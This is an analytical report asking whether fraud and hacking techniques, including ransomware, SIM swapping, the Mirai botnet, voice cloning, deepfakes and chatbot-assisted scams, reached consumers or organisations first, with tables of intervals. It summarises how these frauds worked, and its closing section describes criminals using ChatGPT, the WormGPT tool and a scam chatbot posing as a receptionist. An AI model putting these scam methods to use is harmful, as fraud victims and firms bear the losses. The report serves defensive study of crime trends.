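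The indictment mentions no earlier attacks on consumers by either man. Security Boulevard's *U.S. Charges Two Iranians for SamSam Ransomware Attacks* (2018) notes that so much manual hacking inside a network was more typical of advanced intrusion groups, many of which spy for governments. SamSam therefore seems to combine the kind of extortion used on consumers with break-in methods that other attackers had developed against organisations. SamSam also took in only about $175,000 a month on average, less than half as much as Reveton, so consumer ransomware had not obviously stopped being profitable.

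Maksim Silnikau is a better candidate for someone who took the technique from home users to organisations. SC Media links him to Reveton from 2011. The U.S. Department of Justice has charged him over malicious adverts that reached millions of internet users from October 2013. It also alleges that in May 2021 he created Ransom Cartel, a ransomware operation that attacked companies. If the charges are right, he made the move about ten years after Reveton appeared and five years after SamSam. By then, firms could learn far more from attacks on other firms than from attacks on home users.

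Qaiser attacked companies much sooner, but with a different technique. When advertising agencies realised what he was doing and tried to stop him, he blackmailed them and flooded at least two with internet traffic, which cost them at least £500,000.

A different starting point would change the interval. In 1989 someone mailed about 20,000 floppy disks carrying crude ransomware to magazine subscribers and to delegates of a World Health Organization conference on AIDS, so research bodies were among the earliest targets. In November 2013 the police department of Swansea, Massachusetts, paid about $750 to recover files from CryptoLocker, ransomware that criminals sent out indiscriminately. Its operators probably did not choose the department, since mass ransomware infects office computers as readily as home ones. The interval of three and a half years is therefore the time until somebody designed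 an attack for organisations, which had already become victims by accident.

### Advance-fee fraud, romance fraud and business email compromise

In advance-fee fraud, the victim pays a fee to release a larger sum that does not exist. The Nigerian letters that made it notorious in the 1980s went largely to business people and offered them a share of the proceeds of inflated government contracts. Email later made it cheap to write to the general public, and West African fraud groups also took up romance scams. If we start from the letters, this fraud targeted businesses before consumers.

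The FBI began counting business email compromise in October 2013 and by December 2014 had recorded 2,126 victims and losses of about $215 million. In 2019 the email security company Agari reported on a Nigerian group, which it named Scattered Canary, that had moved from defrauding consumers to defrauding companies. The group began in 2008 with one man's scams on Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, moved on to romance fraud, and turned to companies around 2015. In this case the same people took their experience with consumers into fraud against companies, and the move took about seven years. But Agari sells protection against business email compromise and would have had little reason to write about a group that stuck to romance fraud.

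In August 2019, US prosecutors in Los Angeles charged 80 people, most of them Nigerian, over a network that laundered the proceeds of business email compromise, romance fraud and schemes against the elderly. The charges describe offenders who used the same laundering service for all these crimes during the same years, but they do not establish that the romance fraud came first.

One prominent early case has no known consumer stage. Between 2013 and 2015, Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, posed as a Taiwanese hardware supplier and got Google and Facebook to send him more than $100 million. He was active by the time the FBI's count began, and the case against him involved false invoices and contracts but no romance fraud.

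Groups that moved from romance scams to business email compromise may have benefited most from the money mules they already had. Some romance scam victims will receive money and send it on for someone they believe is their partner, and the FBI has warned that criminals use them in this way. But the groups also had to break into or imitate a business mailbox, find out which invoices were due, and replace months of courtship with one plausible request to change bank details.

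### SIM swapping

In a SIM swap, an offender moves someone's phone number to a SIM card he controls. He first collects the victim's name, number and account details. He then gets the number moved by deceiving or bribing the phone company's staff, or by breaking into their tools. After that he receives the victim's calls and texts, including the one-time codes that many websites send to confirm a login or reset a password.

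The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023), a US government inquiry, mentions an early case of SIM-swap fraud in South Africa in 2007. About a decade later, young offenders in the US were using SIM swaps to steal cryptocurrency and short social media usernames, which collectors buy. In July 2018, California police arrested Joel Ortiz, a student they accused of stealing more than $5 million in cryptocurrency from about 40 people.

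SIM swapping soon spread to companies. In 2023 Joseph O'Connor, a British man, pleaded guilty in New York to crimes that included SIM swaps against executives of a cryptocurrency company in the spring of 2019. He and others used the stolen numbers to get into the company's systems and took about $794,000 that it held for clients. He also admitted taking over celebrities' Snapchat and TikTok accounts, but those takeovers came after the attack on the company, so even his case does not show a move from consumers to organisations.

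O'Connor also took part in the Twitter break-in of July 2020. Several of the people involved were part of the market in stolen usernames. They phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be from its IT department, and gained enough access to take over the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and others. They didn't need to swap a SIM, because the kind of phone call that deceives a mobile operator's staff also worked on Twitter's.

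Lapsus$, a loose group based mainly in the UK and Brazil, stole source code and other data from large technology and telecoms companies, and made its demands and boasts publicly on Telegram. Researchers first tracked it by name between September and December 2021, and by April 2022 it had eight to ten known members, some of them teenagers. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, attackers of this kind got into several organisations through SIM swaps.

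In those attacks the SIM swap was an early step in a longer crime. An offender who takes over a private person's number can empty that person's account, but an employee's number only gives him a way into the employer's systems. Lapsus$ and similar groups then searched for passwords in shared files and internal chat, tricked help desks into resetting accounts, copied data and threatened to publish it. They could also afford to spend more. The Board heard of shop staff who accepted as little as $500 to $1,000 to make fraudulent swaps, while Lapsus$ offered up to $20,000 a week for access to several phone companies.

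The evidence about who brought the technique from attacks on individuals to attacks on companies is better here than for ransomware. By some accounts, Lapsus$ drew members from Recursion Team, a group formed in 2021 that specialised in SIM swaps. However, in the same accounts Lapsus$ had a second parent group, Cyberteam, which had defaced websites and attacked politicians in Brazil from about 2015. The Board found it hard to separate one group's attacks from another's and did not try to settle who did what. It also found that attackers continued to steal cryptocurrency from individuals after they began attacking companies.

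An ordinary SIM swap already involves deceiving a company, the victim's phone operator. Qaiser likewise used bogus companies and false passports to persuade advertising agencies that he was a genuine customer. This kind of experience is likely to transfer best to attacks on organisations, because the offender has already practised on an organisation's employees. This suggests a narrower version of the migration idea, in which the consumer crimes to watch are those where the offender deceives a company to reach the victim.

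In September 2019, about two years before Lapsus$ became known, the FBI warned private companies that criminals were using SIM swaps to get round login codes. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found in 2023 that many organisations still relied on codes sent by text or voice call. Those that used app-based or hardware methods withstood attacks much better. When Lapsus$ tried to take over phone accounts linked to the FBI and the Department of Defense, extra protections on the accounts stopped it.

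### Game servers and the Mirai botnet

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that can be used for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a server with traffic until it cannot respond. The Mirai botnet hijacked cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying a short list of factory-set usernames and passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports that it captured nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and peaked at 600,000.

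The Mirai botnet originated in the market for Minecraft, a popular video game. Players choose between privately run servers, and a successful owner can earn $100,000 a month in summer, according to Techdirt's *How Minecraft Led To The Mirai Botnet*. According to court documents quoted in the article, Mirai was meant mainly as a weapon against business competitors and people its makers held grudges against. PC Gamer's *Internet security expert links massive botnet DDoS attacks to Minecraft disputes* describes an intermittent attack on Hypixel, a large Minecraft server, between 27 and 30 September 2016. The attackers apparently wanted to annoy its players until they went elsewhere.

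The dates do not show Mirai starting in a consumer setting and then spreading to organisations. Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016. Attacks on OVH, a French hosting company, began on 18 September, nine days before the attack on the Minecraft server Hypixel. Three days after the OVH attacks started, Mirai hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with one of the largest floods of traffic on record. Paras Jha, one of Mirai's makers, also admitted attacking the network of Rutgers University, where he was a student, from November 2014. The Minecraft servers were businesses too, so although their customers suffered, by a strict definition the attackers were targeting organisations from the start.

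Mirai spread to other attackers after its makers published the code on a hacking forum on 30 September, and other people were soon running competing versions. Three weeks later, someone used one of them to attack Dyn, a company that directs internet traffic to websites, and disrupted Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably after gaming services, which would make the wider disruption accidental. Some of the commands targeted Dyn and PlayStation addresses together, and the same botnet was also attacking Xbox Live and a company that hosts game servers.

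From 27 September, Akamai, an internet company that took part in the study, ran a program that posed as an infected device and recorded the commands it received. The researchers grouped these into 15,194 attacks on 5,046 victims. The most frequent victim was Lonestar Cell, a Liberian phone company, with 616 attacks, followed by a Brazilian operator of Minecraft servers, with 318. The recording started after the attacks on OVH and Krebs, so it cannot show what Mirai's makers attacked first. Operators attacked game servers and telecoms companies in the same months, as would be expected if both uses spread in parallel once the tool was free.

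At least one attacker worked for hire. In 2019 a British court jailed Daniel Kaye, who had taken money from someone at a rival Liberian phone company to attack Lonestar. The Minecraft quarrels followed much the same pattern, with one business paying or working to knock a competitor offline.

The study also found an earlier warning sign than any game server could have given. On 1 August 2016, computers were already looking up an internet address belonging to the group of control servers behind the Lonestar attacks, 86 days before that group's first recorded attack.

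### Techniques that started at the top

EternalBlue was code that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The US National Security Agency developed it and, according to former officials, used it for about five years to spy on foreign targets. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it on 14 April 2017. Within weeks criminals were using it to install software that mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. WannaCry, ransomware that spread using EternalBlue, appeared on 12 May, infected more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. The US and UK governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry, which would mean that one state had reused another's tool, but the ransom was $300 per computer, an amount suited to consumers.

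The EternalBlue exploit code passed from an intelligence agency to everyone else. Monitoring consumer fraud in 2016 would have revealed nothing about it. The useful warnings came when Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017 and when the code leaked a month later.

Personalised deception by email is a less certain example. Phishing began in the mid-1990s with mass attempts to steal passwords from customers of AOL, an American internet provider. In the summer of 2005, UK and US government agencies warned of emails that were written for particular recipients in government and industry and carried spying software. In 2018 extortionists began sending huge numbers of emails that quoted each recipient's own old password, taken from leaked databases. By then software had made personalising emails almost free, so the order fits the profit model. But no evidence links the extortionists to the spies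 of 2005, and they could easily have had the idea themselves.

### The intervals compared

| Technique | First consumer case | First organisational case | Interval | Evidence of a real link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | Reveton, 2011–12 | SamSam, January 2016 | 3½ to 5 years | Weak for SamSam. One man faces charges over both kinds of crime, but reached companies only in 2021 |
| Advance-fee and romance fraud to business email compromise | Scattered Canary, 2008 | Scattered Canary, about 2015 (others by 2013) | 7 years for this group | Moderate for this group, weak for the crime as a whole |
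| SIM swapping | South Africa, 2007 | Cryptocurrency company, spring 2019 | 12 years, or about 1 from the first big US prosecution | Fairly strong, through shared members and methods |
| Mirai | Minecraft server, September 2016 | OVH, September 2016 | Minus 9 days | Strong for shared code, but the order is wrong and the game servers were businesses |
| EternalBlue | Mass infections, April–May 2017 | Secret use by the NSA, from about 2012 | Minus 5 years | Strong, because the code is the same |
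| Personalised email | Password extortion, 2018 | Spying on government and industry, 2005 | Minus 13 years | Weak |

The intervals between a technique's use against consumers and its use against organisations run from minus thirteen years to plus twelve, a range too wide to base a forecast on. Where the evidence of a link is strongest, either the consumer stage is short or the technique moves from organisations to consumers.

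### Choosing cases with hindsight

This table cannot show how often consumer techniques reach organisations, because it contains cases that people remember, and people mostly remember the ones that ended in a large company. Suppose that over ten years 100 new techniques appear against consumers and 10 of them later reach organisations, while another 30 appear against organisations with no consumer stage. A historian who collects famous examples of migration would find the 10 and report that consumers always came first, but they came first in only a quarter of the 40 techniques that organisations faced. A finance director who hears about a new consumer scam needs a third figure, the chance that it will reach organisations, which is one in ten.

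Starting from an attack on a company and searching backwards for a consumer precedent makes the problem worse, because consumer crimes are so numerous and varied that the search will usually find one. Reveton and SamSam would look like a sequence even if SamSam's developers had never heard of Reveton. The analyst also chooses how far back to look, and for SIM swapping that choice alone changes the interval from about one year to twelve.

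Tables compiled in hindsight can also make intervals look too short, because they leave out techniques that have not yet reached organisations. Suppose ten techniques all appear against consumers in 2010, and five reach organisations after 3 years and five after 12. A table compiled in 2018 would include only the first five and give an average interval of 3 years, when the average for all ten is 7½. Secrecy can make intervals look too long by hiding early use against organisations. The NSA's use of EternalBlue, for example, became public only because of a leak.

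A fairer test would fix the list of techniques before looking at the outcomes. A researcher could take every warning about consumer crime that the FBI published in 2012, follow each technique for ten years, and record whether it reached organisations, when, and through whom. That list would include Reveton, along with the schemes that never reached a company. The researcher could also start with that year's warnings to companies and record whether those techniques later reached consumers.

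## Who was hit first by cloned voices and faces?

The earliest known victims of cloned voices are companies, while the earliest victims of fake faces are private individuals, mostly women whose faces strangers put into pornographic videos. Offenders therefore started with consumers only in the case of faces, unless earlier voice fraud against families went unnoticed. In some cases of both kinds, nobody has shown that the criminals used AI.

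### Cloned voices

| Date | Target | Loss | Who concluded that it was AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | UK energy firm | €220,000 | Its insurer |
| January 2020 | A company's branch manager | $35 million | Emirati investigators |
| February 2020 | Father in Philadelphia | None ($9,000 demanded) | The father |
| By 2022 | Grandparents in Canada | None (C$3,000 withdrawn) | A bank manager |
| May 2024 | WPP, an advertising group | None | The company |
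| February 2025 | Italian business leaders | Nearly €1 million | Press reports |
| June 2025 | US and foreign officials | None known | US State Department |

In the 2019 case, the chief executive of the energy firm thought he was talking to his boss at the German parent company. The caller wanted money sent to a Hungarian supplier within an hour. The executive recognised the slight German accent and the melody of the voice, and paid. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the criminals called again to say that the parent company had repaid the money, and a third time to ask for more. The executive refused because the repayment had not arrived and the last call came from an Austrian number.

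The claim that the callers used AI comes from Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the firm's insurer. He copied his own voice with commercial software and thought the result sounded real, so the method was feasible. But investigators identified no suspects before the police closed the case, and a good mimic could have made the same calls.

The branch manager in the $35 million case heard a voice that sounded like his company's director, announcing an acquisition that a lawyer called Martin Zelner would co-ordinate. He then received emails in both men's names, including a letter of authorisation. Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft* reproduces part of a US court filing on the case, in which the Emirati authorities asked for help tracing the money. They had concluded that the criminals used "deep voice" technology and that at least 17 people took part.

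Journalists found the filing only in October 2021, and they disagree about the victim. AI Business' *UAE Authorities Request US Help in Tracking Down ‘Deep Voice’ Scammers* describes the employee as a bank manager, while Dark Reading's *Deepfake Audio Nabs $35M in Corporate Heist* (2021) describes an employee of a UAE company. The entry on *Voice cloning technology developers* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, identifies the employee as the manager of a Japanese firm's Hong Kong branch. The filing refers to a "Victim Company" and its branch manager, so the usual description of the case as a bank fraud is probably wrong.

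In November 2023 Dubai Police announced 43 arrests over a similar scheme. *Dubai Police arrest gang accused of using AI to steal $36m* (Al Shouk, 2023) reports that the gang hacked an Asian company's email, copied its directors' voices and got branch managers to send $19 million for a confidential acquisition. It took another $17 million from a second company. The total is so close to the 2020 figure that this may be the same investigation, although the police did not say so. The police said the gang consistently targeted company heads and influential businessmen, which does not suggest that it had practised on families.

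The first detailed family case dates from a month after the $35 million fraud. Gary Schildhorn, a lawyer, heard what sounded like his son crying on the phone and saying that he had hit a pregnant woman's car and was under arrest. People posing as a public defender and a court employee then directed Schildhorn to a bitcoin machine, but his real son called him on video before he paid. In *Testimony before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, Schildhorn (2023) said that the voice had his son's exact cadence and that AI was the only explanation he could think of.

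Scam calls that imitate a relative's voice became widely known in 2023. In March, The Washington Post's *They thought loved ones were calling for help* (2023) told of Ruth Card and her husband, who had withdrawn cash to bail out a grandson and were trying to get more. A bank manager stopped them because another customer had received a similar call and learned that the voice was fake. The same month, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, advised people not to trust a familiar voice in an emergency call. In July, ABC News's *Experts warn of rise in scammers using AI to mimic voices* (Green and Weintraub, 2023) described a fake kidnapping call to a mother as an "alleged" AI scam.

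Criminals then copied more public figures. The attempt on WPP used YouTube footage and a clone of its chief executive's voice in a Teams meeting, according to the AI Incident Database's *Unknown voice cloning technology*. In June 2025 someone impersonated Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, and contacted at least five senior officials, apparently to get information or access to accounts.

The Italian calls of February 2025 are harder to classify. The callers used the voice of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked business leaders for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, the one confirmed victim, appears to have paid as a private individual, which would group him with the parents. But the callers chose him because he was rich, as they would choose a company. This type of fraud also predates voice cloning. In 2015 and 2016, fraudsters posing as France's defence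 minister asked wealthy people for money to free hostages, and one of them wore a silicone mask of the minister on video calls. They took more than €50 million.

### Which calls used AI?

Criminals have long made family-emergency scam calls without software. In August 2025 US prosecutors charged 13 people over call centres in the Dominican Republic that had taken more than $5 million from over 400 people, whose average age was 84. According to the Department of Justice's *Thirteen Individuals Charged for Operating Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme*, an "opener" posed as a grandchild who had been in an accident and a "closer" posed as the grandchild's lawyer. Managers handed out scripts and kept a scoreboard. Sometimes callers rang back to say a pregnant woman had lost her baby in the crash.

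Schildhorn's callers told nearly the same story, as did the Montreal callers described in the IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged* (2026), who allegedly defrauded people in more than 40 US states between 2021 and 2024. Neither set of charges mentions AI.

A frightened relative's certainty about the voice is weak evidence that it was cloned. The Washington Post cites FTC figures of over 5,100 phone frauds in 2022 in which someone posed as a friend or relative. If none of those calls used cloning but one in twenty victims swore that the voice was exact, there would still be about 255 apparent clones that year.

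The dates of the early family cases are another reason for doubt. Hany Farid, a professor of digital forensics, told the newspaper in March 2023 that 30 seconds of audio was enough to copy a voice, but that it had taken much more a year or two earlier. Card got her call in 2022 or before, and Schildhorn got his in 2020, when few private people probably had enough recordings online. Schildhorn's caller also mentioned a possible broken nose, which would explain a voice that sounded slightly wrong.

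Doubts persist about whether newer cases involved cloning. Investigators only "surmised" that a clone deceived a father in Washington state in 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review. Frank on Fraud's *No One Believes She Was Victim Of An AI Clone Scam* describes how many people online did not believe an Illinois mother who said that AI had copied her daughter. Detection software has not settled such disputes. In a test that Michigan Public (2024) published, journalists told one detection company which service had made their fake clips. The company's updated tool then caught most of the clips but also labelled more real voices as AI than before. Detectors may have improved since, but they need a recording, and few people record an unexpected call.

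Companies can get a case investigated more easily than individuals can. The energy firm's insurer paid its claim and so had a reason to investigate, and authorities in two countries were involved in the case of the $35 million loss. Philadelphia police would not act because Schildhorn had lost nothing, and Card did not go to the police for the same reason. Dozens of other victims have since contacted Schildhorn, many of them too embarrassed to speak publicly. Confirmed cases will therefore tend to involve companies, regardless of whom criminals attacked first. This bias works against the one created by the far larger number of consumer cases.

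Earlier consumer cases may well have gone unnoticed. Philipp Amann of Europol, the European police agency, warned in 2019 that other AI frauds might be unreported or undetected. But companies also keep fraud quiet. The energy firm was never publicly named, and the $35 million fraud stayed out of the news for 21 months. To show that families were hit first, there would have to be a cloned-voice call to a family before March 2019, and no well-documented one has come to light. On the present record, cloned voices were used against a company 11 months before they were used against a family if Schildhorn was right about AI, and about three or four years before if the first real family cases date from 2022 or 2023.

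### Fake faces

| Date | Target | Use of the face |
|---|---|---|
| From late 2017 | Celebrities, then private women | Sexual videos and images |
| From 2018 | Chinese tax authority | Identity check |
| By June 2022 | US employers | Job interviews |
| September 2022 to July 2023 | Hong Kong finance companies | Identity check |
| About 2022 onwards | Romance scam victims | Video clips, then live calls |
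| April 2023 | Businessman in China | Live call from a "friend" |
| January 2024 | Arup, an engineering firm | Pre-recorded video meeting |
| November 2024 | Public servants in Singapore | Sexual images for blackmail |

Sexual videos came first. Late in 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos altered to show famous actresses' faces, and the username became a general term for AI imitations. From January 2018 a free program let other people make such videos. That April, harassers spread a fake sex video of the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub. In 2019 an app called DeepNude turned ordinary photos of women into fake nudes for $50. Its maker withdrew it within days.

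Such videos do not have to deceive anyone or persuade anyone to send money. Many viewers know they are fake, and the maker may want only amusement or revenge. A fraudster could learn from them how to fake a face, but not how to approach a victim or collect a payment.

Blackmail is the clearest example of an abuse that hit consumers before organisations. In June 2023 the FBI warned that extortionists were turning people's social media photos into sexual images and demanding money. Almost a year and a half later, in November 2024, more than 100 public servants from over 30 agencies in Singapore received emails containing such images and demanding $50,000 in cryptocurrency. However, the blackmailers apparently wanted the employees' own money, not their agencies', and no evidence connects them to the earlier offenders.

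Faked identity checks targeted organisations from the start. Many services ask new customers to film their faces so that software can compare them with an identity document. Prosecutors in Shanghai said in 2021 that two people had been getting past the tax authority's face check since 2018. The pair bought photos of strangers, animated them so that the faces nodded and blinked, and issued false invoices worth about $76 million.

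A scheme in Hong Kong used stolen identities and a face-swapping program to apply for HK$200,000 (about $26,000) in online loans. Police arrested nine people in August 2023, and the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, describes the case as the city's first detected use of AI face-swapping. The people whose identities were stolen were also victims, but the gang had to deceive a lender. Private individuals don't run identity checks, so nobody could have tried the technique on them first.

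The same is true of job interviews. In June 2022 the FBI reported complaints about applicants for remote jobs who used stolen identities, and whose lips did not always match their voices on video. Two years later KnowBe4, a US security training company, revealed that it had hired a North Korean who had passed four video interviews. He used a stolen identity and an AI-altered stock photo, and apparently did not need software to replace his face during the calls. In March 2026 a Tokyo company interviewed an applicant who seemed to have the face of Kenbun Yoshii, a real IT executive. According to the AI Incident Database, investigators noticed faults in the picture and sound.

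Romance scammers have a more obvious need for live face swaps, because their victims ask for video calls. In April 2024 the criminologist David Maimon told Wired that the Yahoo Boys, a loose network of Nigerian fraudsters, had been trying out deepfake clips for about two years and had moved to live calls in the previous year. A Michigan woman lost $26,000 to a man she met on Tinder, whose Skype calls reportedly used AI video. In October 2024 Hong Kong police made arrests over a $46 million deepfake romance fraud against men in several Asian countries, including Singapore and India, according to International Business Times' *Hong Kong Tech And Digitial Media Graduates Arrested* (2024).

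A fraudster also used a live face swap to deceive a businessman in China in April 2023. Posing as a friend on a video call, the fraudster asked for help with a bidding deposit, and the businessman sent 4.3 million yuan (about $620,000). Police in the city of Baotou publicised the case the following month.

The Arup fraud used a different technique, though it looks like the next step. An employee in the Hong Kong office received an email from someone posing as the UK-based chief financial officer, then joined a video meeting about confidential transactions. Everybody else in the meeting was fake, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), which reported the first police account. The criminals had found the real executives on YouTube and prepared the video in advance, so nobody in it could answer a question. They ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message.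 The employee transferred about HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 payments to five accounts. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that the criminals used fake voices and images, as Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong* reports, so the use of AI is better established here than in the 2019 voice case.

Whether consumers were hit first depends on which uses of a fake face count as the same technique. If all of them do, the sexual videos of 2017 came first, more than six years before the Arup case. If only live face swaps count, some of the job applicants may have used them by 2022, before the romance scams and the Baotou case of 2023. Romance scammers may also have used pre-recorded fake videos to support requests for money about two years before the Arup case.

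It is uncertain whether consumers or organisations were hit first. David McClellan, founder of Social Catfish, a company that investigates online identities, told AARP that he had not seen "one decent AI scam" before 2024 and that deepfakes surged from March of that year, which was after Arup lost money to a deepfake fraud. However, McClellan knows mainly about people who come to his company. Hong Kong's police had recorded three deepfake frauds by the end of May 2024, and organisations lost the money in all three. The police had also found 21 fake clips of officials and celebrities, mostly from adverts for suspicious investments, but had no reports of anyone losing money to them.

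### Tools, scripts and people

Tools link the deepfake abuse of women to deepfake fraud more clearly than people do. The developer of DeepFaceLab, a free program popular with makers of sexual deepfakes, later released DeepFaceLive, which swaps faces during a call. Face-swapping could plausibly have spread from abuse to fraud this way, but anyone could download both programs, so it is just as plausible that abusers and fraudsters adopted them independently. Nobody has published which software the criminals who defrauded Arup used.

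A biometrics firm quoted by Biometric Update says criminals share voice-cloning tools on the dark web, which would make them available to criminals whatever their targets. A seller of hoax emergency calls known as Torswats reportedly used synthetic voices in calls about both schools and private homes. There is no sign that the homes came first.

The two early voice frauds also follow older scripts. In January 2020 a caller using a director's voice introduced a lawyer, and in February a caller using a son's voice did the same. Fake lawyers had been contacting families long before then, and fraudsters posing as executives were already inventing secret acquisitions, so the similarity is weak evidence that one fraud copied the other.

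The Yahoo Boys are the most promising group to study for signs of scammers shifting their targets from individuals to organisations, since Nigerian fraud groups had already moved from romance scams to business email compromise. The Arup case does not help, because as of June 2024 police were still investigating and had announced no arrests.

### Did the expensive techniques start with rich targets?

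The known voice-cloning cases fit this prediction fairly well. One method in 2019 was to stitch together samples of a voice, which took many hours of recordings. Executives' speeches and interviews could supply these, but few grandchildren had been recorded that much. The criminals also had to learn who reported to whom and arrange accounts abroad. Suppose all this cost $5,000 per attempt. If each success brought in the $243,000 that the energy firm lost, the fraud would be profitable when more than about 2% of attempts succeeded. At the $9,000 that Schildhorn's callers wanted, it would need a success rate of about 56% to break even, and at the $2,207 that Card withdrew, it would lose money even if every call succeeded.

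By March 2023 a cloning service cost as little as $5 a month and needed only a short sample, and reports from families were multiplying. The price and sample length don't depend on who the victims were, which makes the match between easier cloning and those reports more convincing. However, the software may not have been expensive in 2019 either, since Kirsch found a commercial product that worked. Recordings and research probably made up most of the cost.

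Cloned faces fit the prediction less well than cloned voices. The Arup meeting does fit, because faking several colleagues convincingly took enough work that it needed a rich target. The early use of live face swaps in romance scams also fits, because a swap adds little work to a scam that already takes weeks of messages. The Hong Kong loan fraud does not fit, because it was cheap to run and brought in little but targeted companies from the start. The prediction does not account for whether consumers have any safeguard that a given technique could defeat, and it does not cover sexual deepfakes made for amusement or revenge.

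### How much warning could a firm have had?

The most useful public warning about cloned voices was The Wall Street Journal's report of 30 August 2019 on the energy firm. It appeared four and a half months before the $35 million fraud, which left time to tell branch managers that a director's voice on the phone proved nothing. No consumer case could have given that warning. The FTC's alert of March 2023 preceded the WPP attempt by about 14 months, but it came more than three years after the newspaper's report. It added that cloning had become cheap and needed little audio, so even a firm whose managers never spoke in public could now expect such calls.

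Consumer cases were more useful as a warning about faked faces than about cloned voices. The Baotou police publicised their case eight months before the Arup fraud, and it showed that a familiar face on a video call could be fake. The Arup employee needed to know this, because he was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside (Fortune, 2024). However, companies had already been warned in the 2019 article, in which Irakli Beridze, a United Nations crime researcher, imagined a video call that faked a chief executive's voice and expressions, and said that the victim would have no doubts at all.

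Hong Kong police described the Arup fraud to reporters on 4 February 2024, but the warning did not prevent another loss in the city. On 20 May, a trading company's employee received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as its chief financial officer in the UK, joined a video meeting that lasted nearly 30 minutes, and sent almost HK$4 million. Calling the real officer's usual number would probably have stopped both frauds, and companies had heard that advice for years because of business email compromise.

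## Who was hit first by misuse of chatbots, AI agents and AI-made images?

The published cases don't clearly show whether chatbot misuse hit individuals or organisations first. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, criminals who target individuals and criminals who target companies gained access to it at the same time, and both could use it to write fluent text. AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps with little supervision, came later, and the best-documented early criminal to rely on one extorted money from organisations. Faked photos of damage have mostly cost shops and insurers money, because private individuals rarely have to pay refunds.

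### Chatbots

In July 2023 SlashNext, which sells email security, reported that someone on a hacking forum was selling WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. One of its researchers asked WormGPT to write an email pressing an account manager to pay a false invoice, and found the result unsettlingly good. The next month the security company Sophos published a message from a romance scam. The scammer seems to have pasted in a chatbot's answer without reading it, including a remark that a language model has no feelings.

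On this evidence, individuals were hit first, because the romance message reached a real person and the invoice email was a demonstration. But only a careless slip gave the romance scammer away. An accountant who receives a well-written false invoice can't tell whether AI wrote it, so firms may have been hit just as early in cases that no one can date.

OpenAI's first public report on misuse of its models, in February 2024, was about hackers working for governments, some of whom had used ChatGPT to draft phishing emails. The first scam case followed a year later, in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025). A network that appeared to operate from Cambodia used ChatGPT to translate and write messages for a romance scam on X, Facebook, Instagram and the messaging app LINE. It often approached American men in their forties who worked in medicine, by replying to their posts about golf.

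The same report covers people who used ChatGPT to get remote jobs under false names, much as North Korean workers have done. They wrote CVs to match each vacancy, invented referees and used the chatbot's answers in interviews. Once hired, they used it to do the work and to think up excuses for avoiding video calls. The report describes the romance scam eight pages after this fraud, so its account of the scam gave employers no early warning.

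OpenAI's later reports also put the two kinds of target side by side.

| Report | Against individuals | Against organisations |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Romance scam | False applicants for remote jobs |
| June 2025 | Scam offering pay for trivial tasks | False applicants, with automated CVs |
| October 2025 | Fake investment firms | Phishing emails for spying |
| February 2026 | Fake dating agency and fake law firms | Emails to US state officials and policy analysts |

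These dates are weak evidence of who was hit first. They are publication dates, which may fall long after the misuse began, and OpenAI chooses which cases to publish.

The task scam described in OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, began with text messages offering high pay for easy work, such as more than $5 for liking a TikTok video, although some sellers of likes charge under $10 for a thousand. Recruits then had to pay deposits, sometimes of several hundred dollars, to unlock their supposed earnings. The scammers used ChatGPT mostly to translate victims' messages into Chinese and their own replies into English, Swahili, German or one of three other languages.

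In October a second OpenAI report called *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described scam networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. One network invited people to WhatsApp groups about investing, where they watched an "investment expert" talk to several eager investors. The scammers controlled all of those accounts and had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block. The report also described spies who targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American academics and think tanks. They used ChatGPT to write short, polite emails from invented academics and conference organisers. OpenAI found that both the scammers and the spies were mainly speeding up work they already did.

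Companies could have learned from these scams that good English no longer suggests an honest sender, though ten minutes of using ChatGPT in 2022 could also have shown them this.

Automated conversation is a better candidate for a technique that started with consumers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency for young men in Indonesia, very probably run from Cambodia. Its paid social media adverts targeted men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, and linked to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram, where automated replies and staff using ChatGPT kept him talking and steered him to a dating platform with invented members. A "mentor" then set him a series of increasingly expensive "missions", such as buying a VIP card or putting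 down a hotel deposit. The staff estimated a final sum for each man, which they called the "kill", and blocked him once he had sent all he could.

The network relied most on automation at the start, when most men would presumably drop out, and people took over when a victim was ready to pay. This fits the profit model, in which cheap conversation makes it worthwhile to approach large numbers of consumers. OpenAI thinks the network probably defrauded hundreds of people a month, although its main evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. It also thinks the targeted adverts did much to attract victims, so automated conversation alone may not explain the results.

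This technique would migrate only if offenders found a use for it against firms. For example, a chatbot could talk to hundreds of junior employees until one revealed who approves payments. If the people behind such an attack had also run chatbots like the Indonesian receptionist, it would be the clearest case of migration in chatbot fraud so far.

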